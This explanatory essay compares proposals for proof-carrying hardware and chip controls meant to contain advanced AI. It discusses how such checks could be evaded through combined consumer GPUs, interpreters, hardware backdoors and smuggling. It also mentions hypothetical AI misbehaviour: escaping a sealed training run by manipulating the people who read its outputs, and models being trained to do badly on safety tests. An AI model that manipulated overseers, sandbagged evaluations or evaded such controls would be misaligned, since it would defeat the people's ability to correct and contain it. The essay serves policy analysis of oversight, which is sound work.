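Tegmark and Omohundro want a global industry standard under which certain hardware and operating systems run only proof-carrying code. The proof must show that the code meets specifications that match the risk, so code on a machine that could do more harm would have to meet stricter ones. They call such a machine "provably compliant hardware". A secured component inside it checks each program or action against a formal rule and blocks it if the check fails.

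The operating system could save time by recording which proofs it has checked, so that each program needs checking only once. It would have to check a program again if even one byte of the program changed, or if the specification changed.

They compare the policy to drug regulation, in which a company must convince government-appointed experts that a drug is safe before selling it. For AI, the law would require makers of "sufficiently powerful hardware" to build in the check. Enforcement would be automatic because the hardware would not run a program without a proof, whereas a drug company can break the law and be fined later.

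The proposal would apply first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems, and the factories and supply chains that produce them. It wouldn't require proofs for washing machines. It also doesn't define "sufficiently powerful", the phrase that determines the rule's scope.

### Why they think it is worth the cost

Engineers usually accept a small chance of failure. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro explains that this works for aircraft because birds hit engines by accident, but wouldn't work against a hostile AI, which would look for weak points. An attacker may need less than a week to find a flaw that chance would expose once in a million years.

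A company's own precautions don't solve this problem, because other people can get hold of its models. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the weights of one Meta model leaked within a week of its release to researchers. Omohundro adds that somebody removed the safety training from an open Meta model in a day for $800. A check inside the chip would apply to anyone who had the weights.

They expect the infrastructure to be expensive but think survival justifies the cost, and they ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world's economic output was about $105 trillion in 2023, so $1 trillion is about 1% of one year's output. Even a modest reduction in the risk of extinction would be well worth that much.

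That argument is sound if the rule works and nothing less burdensome works as well. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, estimates a roughly 50% chance that the rule would significantly reduce the risk if the whole world adopted it. He finds it hard to see how the world would agree to it.

### From powerful chips to ordinary ones

A rule for powerful chips is easier to enforce than a rule for all chips, but people can combine weak chips into a strong system. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Suppose somebody has 1,000 consumer graphics processors that each do 4 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, about half the peak speed of a top gaming card from 2022. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁶ a second, so the same amount of arithmetic takes

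3 × 10²³ / (4 × 10¹⁶) = 7.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about three months. A rule that exempted gaming cards would allow this unless it also limited how many of them people could connect.

The estimate ignores memory limits and communication between cards, which would slow the run down, perhaps by a lot. At two bytes each, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, while one of these cards holds 24. Sending one full update to the weights over a 100-megabit home connection would take almost eight hours, and training needs thousands of updates. Putting the cards in one building with fast cables would help, but would also make them easier to find.

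GPT-3 is also a weak model by the standards of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same 1,000 cards 79 years, so a rule for powerful chips could hold back the largest runs for some time. The rule would become less effective as training methods improved, and regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. If the number of operations needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need a run only the size of GPT-3's in a little over eight years.

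Running a trained model takes much less computation than training one. Omohundro said in 2023 that his Mac could run language models at about 20 tokens a second. If a rule requiring safety proofs is meant to stop people from misusing leaked weights, it has to cover laptops too.

A Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 kilobytes of memory, is surely too small to need regulating. Nobody knows at what size, between that machine and a data centre, computers become dangerous, so a cautious regulator would set the limit low. The simplest way to leave no gap would be to cover every device that can run arbitrary programs.

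### Computers that nobody meant to build

Such a regulator would have trouble finding all the Turing-complete systems. (The rule would have to ignore the limited memory of real devices.) Gwern Branwen's catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists systems whose designers never intended them to be Turing-complete.

Many of the entries rely on Rule 110, a procedure for updating a row of 0s and 1s. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except that it becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are all 1. Starting with a single 1, and treating everything beyond the edges as 0, the first few rows are:

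```
0 0 0 1 0
0 0 1 1 0
0 1 1 1 0
1 1 0 1 0
```

With a long enough row and the right starting pattern, this rule can carry out any computation, so anything that can read neighbouring cells and update them in this way is Turing-complete. The image format SVG can do this, and so can CSS, the language that sets the colours and layout of web pages, although for years CSS needed a user to keep clicking the mouse. PowerPoint animations can also imitate a Turing machine if a user keeps clicking. Programmers have also shown that *Doom* can run using only `mov`, the instruction that copies data on Intel-type processors.

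A rule for everything Turing-complete would therefore apply to picture files and slide shows. Designers can prevent a format from being Turing-complete by limiting it, and sometimes they do so by accident. A 50-byte JPEG XL image can run Rule 110, a Turing-complete cellular automaton, but the format divides pictures into squares at most 1,024 pixels wide, which severely restricts what the automaton can compute.

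Most of these systems are harmless. Whether a system is Turing-complete matters less for safety than what it can access. An SVG picture that runs Rule 110, for example, is extremely slow and can't delete a file unless the program displaying it allows that. The catalogue's most serious case is JBIG2, an image-compression format. Attackers built a virtual computer out of its operations and used it to hack dissidents, but they also needed a memory overflow in the software that read the images. A proof of memory safety for that software would have ruled out the overflow.

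### Programs supplied as data

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. It takes a program p and an input x and does whatever p would do with x:

U(p, x) = p(x)

To the hardware, the interpreter U is the program, and the program p that it runs is only data. Suppose a computer accepts a Python interpreter because it comes with a proof that it follows the definition of Python exactly. If a user then runs a Python file that deletes every document on the disk, the interpreter will delete them, because following the definition of Python means carrying out the file's instructions.

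If even one program in the language can violate a property, the interpreter can violate it too, because someone can give it that program to run. A useful proof about an interpreter therefore has to be about something that no program in the language can do.

The rule's designers could respond by requiring a proof for every program an interpreter runs, but they would then have to decide what counts as a program. Spreadsheets contain formulas, web pages contain scripts, and the catalogue shows that pictures can contain computations. A language model is similar because its behaviour comes from its weights, which the code that runs it treats as data.

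Alternatively, they could limit what the interpreter lets any program do, as a browser does when it blocks scripts from reading the user's files. This is the better solution, and it would make a universal rule surprisingly easy to satisfy. Engineers could prove that a compartment never lets anything out and then run all unverified software inside such compartments. However, a compartment that lets a program display text also lets it display instructions for making a poison.

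How hard a universal rule would be to meet depends mostly on its specification. Requiring that no program access another program's memory is achievable, and ordinary processors already enforce something close to it. It would be far more valuable to require that no program help anyone do harm, but nobody can state that requirement formally.

### AI without endless loops

A transformer can be written in a language that isn't Turing-complete, so banning Turing-complete languages might not prevent dangerous AI, even though programs in the remaining languages always finish and are easier to verify. To produce one token, a transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer does a number of multiplications and additions that depends only on the length of the input. A programmer can write this with loops whose limits are set before they start, and the number of layers left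 serves as a termination measure for the loop over layers.

A model with seven billion weights does about 14 billion operations per token, because it multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a total. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 14 trillion operations, plus some extra work for attention. If the program stops at 100,000 tokens, the number of operations in the whole conversation also has a fixed limit. Training has a fixed limit too, because developers choose the number of steps in advance.

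So the ban would outlaw ordinary web browsers while allowing people to train and run language models. An AI agent could still write its own programs, but only in the permitted language. Proving that a model finishes its answer is easy, but it doesn't show whether the answer is dangerous.

Because the amount of work in a training run is fixed, a chip can calculate how many operations the run will need before it begins. Regulators can therefore enforce limits on the run's size much more easily than limits on what the model learns.

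### Proofs for existing software

A universal rule would also need proofs for the software people already use, or verified replacements. The seL4 proof has 23 lines for each line of C. The Linux kernel has around 40 million lines, so at the same ratio its proof would have

40 million × 23 = 920 million lines

A team of Claude agents wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at about 1.2 million lines a day. At that speed, the Linux proof would take a little over two years, or less if several teams worked at once.

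This is only an illustration. seL4's developers designed it for verification and kept it small, while Linux uses many threads and has thousands of drivers written by different companies. Linux also has no complete specification to prove it against, and developers change it every day. Lines of Isabelle and Lean don't represent equal amounts of work either. On the other hand, most computers use only a small part of Linux's 40 million lines, so a useful proof could leave out the rest.

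We can also infer little about human labour from the ratio. Linux is about 4,600 times as long as seL4, so verifying it would take about 51,000 person-years if the effort grew in proportion to length, and more than 230 million if it grew with the square of the length.

Replacing Linux with something designed for proof may be easier than verifying Linux itself. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple, also known as Davidad, says that for AI data centres, somebody would have to add Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verify them. He expects this to take a great deal of intellectual labour, some of which AI may already be able to do.

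Computers that required a safety proof would still reject some safe programs, as Rice's theorem guarantees for any nontrivial rule about behaviour. Suppose a scientist writes a 20-line script to use once. If the rule only requires the script to stay in its own folder, a compartment provides the proof automatically. If the rule concerns what the script computes, the scientist has to specify the correct result and prove that the script produces it before running it for the first time. A strict rule would also stop programmers from running unfinished programs to find out what is wrong with them, which they often do.

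### Training a network under the rule

McCluskey's main objection is that Tegmark and Omohundro's plan seems to rule out its own first step, training neural networks. The networks are meant to discover algorithms, which other tools then turn into verified code. But a network must run many times during training, before anyone has proved anything about it. McCluskey concludes that if powerful GPUs run only proof-carrying code, nobody can train new AI systems on them.

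McCluskey also suggests that the training program could carry a proof about itself, rather than about the network, showing that no information leaves the training run except through the process that checks safety. This is the same solution as the compartment around an interpreter. He can't say how to build it, but he doesn't rule out that a future AI could.

A sealed training run would make AI development much harder. If the extracted code failed its safety proof, researchers would want to experiment with the network to find out why, and McCluskey thinks the paper downplays the drawbacks of forbidding this. Letting them see the network's outputs would give an AI system another way to escape, because it might manipulate the people reading them. He guesses that if insurers demanded safety proofs for advanced GPUs, AI progress would pause for one to ten years. The pause could end because the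 proofs succeeded or because enforcement failed.

In the podcast, Omohundro suggests that only carefully vetted groups might be allowed to train models in large data centres. That would let training continue, but its safety would depend on a licence and the people who hold it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also describe controls that need no proof about the network. A GPU could be built to stop unless it received a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator would issue to approved projects. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut down an AI system by not sending more. McCluskey likes this idea for systems near human level, because the AI runs out of computing power unless people cooperate. Verifying that a chip stops without tokens is much easier than verifying that the model running on it is harmless.

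### Old chips and home-made ones

New rules for hardware don't change the chips people already own. Omohundro had heard that Nvidia would sell a million of its H100 chips in 2023. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand of them could do the arithmetic used to train GPT-3 in about nine days. Governments would have to buy back or seize such chips, or wait years for them to wear out.

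Inspectors could conceivably enforce the requirement for new AI chips by watching the few factories in the world that can make the most advanced ones. They couldn't watch the production of every Turing-complete device, because hobbyists build working processors from individual transistors. These processors are far too slow for modern AI, but a universal rule would still cover them. To enforce it, officials would have to monitor sales of simple electronic parts and search people's homes.

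Attackers could also corrupt the hardware that does the checking. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a demonstration in which researchers hid a tiny capacitor in a chip's design. It charged a little each time a rare instruction ran, and opened a back door once full. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to prevent such attacks with protected factories and chips designed for easy inspection. Omohundro acknowledges a different weakness in sensors that erase a chip's keys when somebody tampers with it. An enemy who can't take over a machine can still disable it by triggering the sensors. That may be acceptable for a military drone, but less so for every computer in a hospital.

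### Who writes the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the rules but not to decide individual cases. Omohundro argues that an official who could approve a DNA order would be a target for bribery, blackmail and persuasion by AI. The same reasoning applies to anyone who can change the rules. Yet somebody has to be able to change them, because a rule for DNA synthesisers might turn out to block an essential drug, or an AI might find a way round it.

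He proposes a hierarchy of rules. "Meta-contracts" would govern how people create and change the rules below them, perhaps by vote, and the highest would resemble a constitution. A proof checker could confirm that each new rule is consistent with those above it. He calls these initial thoughts and leaves most of the details open.

A proof of consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the highest rules are good. The rule "Every messaging program sends a copy to the police" is precise enough for engineers to prove that a program follows it, with the same rigor DeepMind used to prove secrecy for its Signal test program. Omohundro accepts that the technology is morally neutral and that "we could create a terrible dystopia" if a draconian force controlled the rules. More tamper-resistant hardware would make such a mistake harder for citizens to undo.

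Fights over control of computers began long before this proposal. In a talk titled *The Coming War on General Computation*, Doctorow (2011) argued that lawmakers misunderstand computers because they think of programs as features that can be removed, as hands-free phones can be banned from cars while the cars still work. Doctorow thinks computers are more like wheels. Nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, and nobody can build a computer that runs every program except the ones that lawmakers or companies dislike.

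Doctorow thinks the nearest approximation is a computer with spyware, which enforces other people's policies against its owner's wishes. His examples are attempts to stop illegal copying. Sony put hidden software on six million music CDs to watch for programs that tried to copy them. Nintendo's 3DS game console checked whether its owner had altered its software, and disabled itself if so. Copy protection still failed, because one expert could break it and share the method with everybody.

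Rice's theorem supports Doctorow's claim for any rule about what programs do. Proof-carrying hardware would refuse some good programs along with the bad ones, so it would not be a general-purpose computer in Doctorow's sense. It needn't spy on its owner, since anyone could inspect a published checker and its rules. But the owner couldn't turn the checker off, and that loss of control is Doctorow's main complaint. He also conceded that some future programs would frighten even him.

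### Checks on AI chips only

A narrower proposal would add a programmable check to AI chips and leave ordinary computers unchanged. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that ARIA commissioned. Each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which has access to all data and instructions going in and out. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, it erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

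The guarantee processor can confirm claims about how somebody used the chip, such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", without revealing the model. Chips exchange authenticated messages, so they can add up the work done on thousands of them. This prevents people from disguising a large run by splitting it into small pieces, at least among chips that have the mechanism. The processor can optionally enforce rules too, for example by refusing a large run without a valid licence or requiring safety tests during training.

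Petrie and colleagues allow for different parties to set the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. Chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Dalrymple, one of Petrie's co-authors, suggests in his talk that rules could change as often as every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency.

He also sets conditions that answer part of Doctorow's complaint. The mechanism must never help an authority spy on the chip's owner, whatever updates it receives. It may block a computation only under a published policy. It must also work on a computer that can receive data but not send any, because otherwise the safety check might give a dangerous AI a way to communicate with the outside world.

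These guarantees concern how a chip is used, and most of them do little to show whether a program is safe. A limit on operations is a crude substitute for a limit on dangerous abilities. Required tests come closer to measuring those abilities, but Petrie and colleagues describe stopping developers from training a model to do badly on the tests as a very difficult open problem. The design also doesn't restrict older chips or consumer hardware, so it doesn't prevent the harm that small models running on them can do.

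Progress has been slower than supporters hoped. They wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In a later essay, IFP, a US think tank, still asks for about $30 million over three years to reach a mature prototype.

In 2026 the US Congress took up a much simpler check in the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, exported chips would need a mechanism for verifying whether somebody had diverted them illegally, within a year of the act becoming law (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Regular audits at the buyer's site could be enough, but Rehman objects that smugglers can prepare for an audit unless it comes without warning.

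The strictest option is for the chip to answer signals that reveal roughly where it is. For example, a trusted computer can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. In verification terms, the test is sound, because a distant chip can't look near unless somebody has copied its key, but it is not complete, because a slow network can make a nearby chip look far away.

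The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them, though it never put this in writing. By December the annual defence bill included language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The act would require chips to show where they are, but not what they are running.

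### Checks on dangerous machines or critical software

Governments could instead require checks only on machines that can cause a catastrophe directly. Omohundro compares this to a guardrail on a mountain road, which stops people from going over the edge however well or badly they drive. A DNA synthesiser, for example, might accept orders from an AI running on any computer, but only if each order came with either a proof that it contains no forbidden sequence or a digital signature from a public-health official.

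This rule does not cover people's own computers, and a few thousand machines are easier to inspect than billions. But it does not prevent harm that needs no special machine, such as fraud or a cyberattack, and the list of dangerous machines may be incomplete. Omohundro said in 2023 that nobody had yet built even a small demonstration of the whole approach. ARIA, which had funded work on physical systems, has since moved most of its effort to cybersecurity.

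The least intrusive rule would require proofs only for critical software, such as operating-system kernels, encryption libraries and the programs that control power stations. It would restrict what companies may sell for these purposes but not what anyone may run at home. It also has the most evidence behind it, since AI systems proved properties of this kind of software in the autumn of 2026. The rule would not limit an AI system's own code. A hostile AI would find fewer weaknesses to exploit, but could still persuade people or use software that the rule didn't cover.

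| Rule | What it would check | What it gives up | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Turing-complete device | Each program, against one or more specifications | Privacy and many safe programs, if the specification is strict | No workable method of enforcement |
| Powerful hardware | Each program on GPUs and similar chips | Ordinary and older chips, and possibly AI training | A proposal |
| AI chips, with flexible guarantees | Size of training runs, licences, tests, location | Any proof that a program is safe | Design work, with simpler location checks before Congress |
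| Dangerous machines | Each order or command | Harm that needs no such machine | A proposal, with related pilot projects |
| Critical software | Kernels, encryption and similar code | Any limit on what an AI system computes | Proofs exist for some widely used programs |

Governments could adopt more than one of these rules, and the narrower ones support each other. A synthesiser's check gives little protection if an intruder can rewrite the software that performs it, so engineers would have to verify that software before anyone could trust the check.
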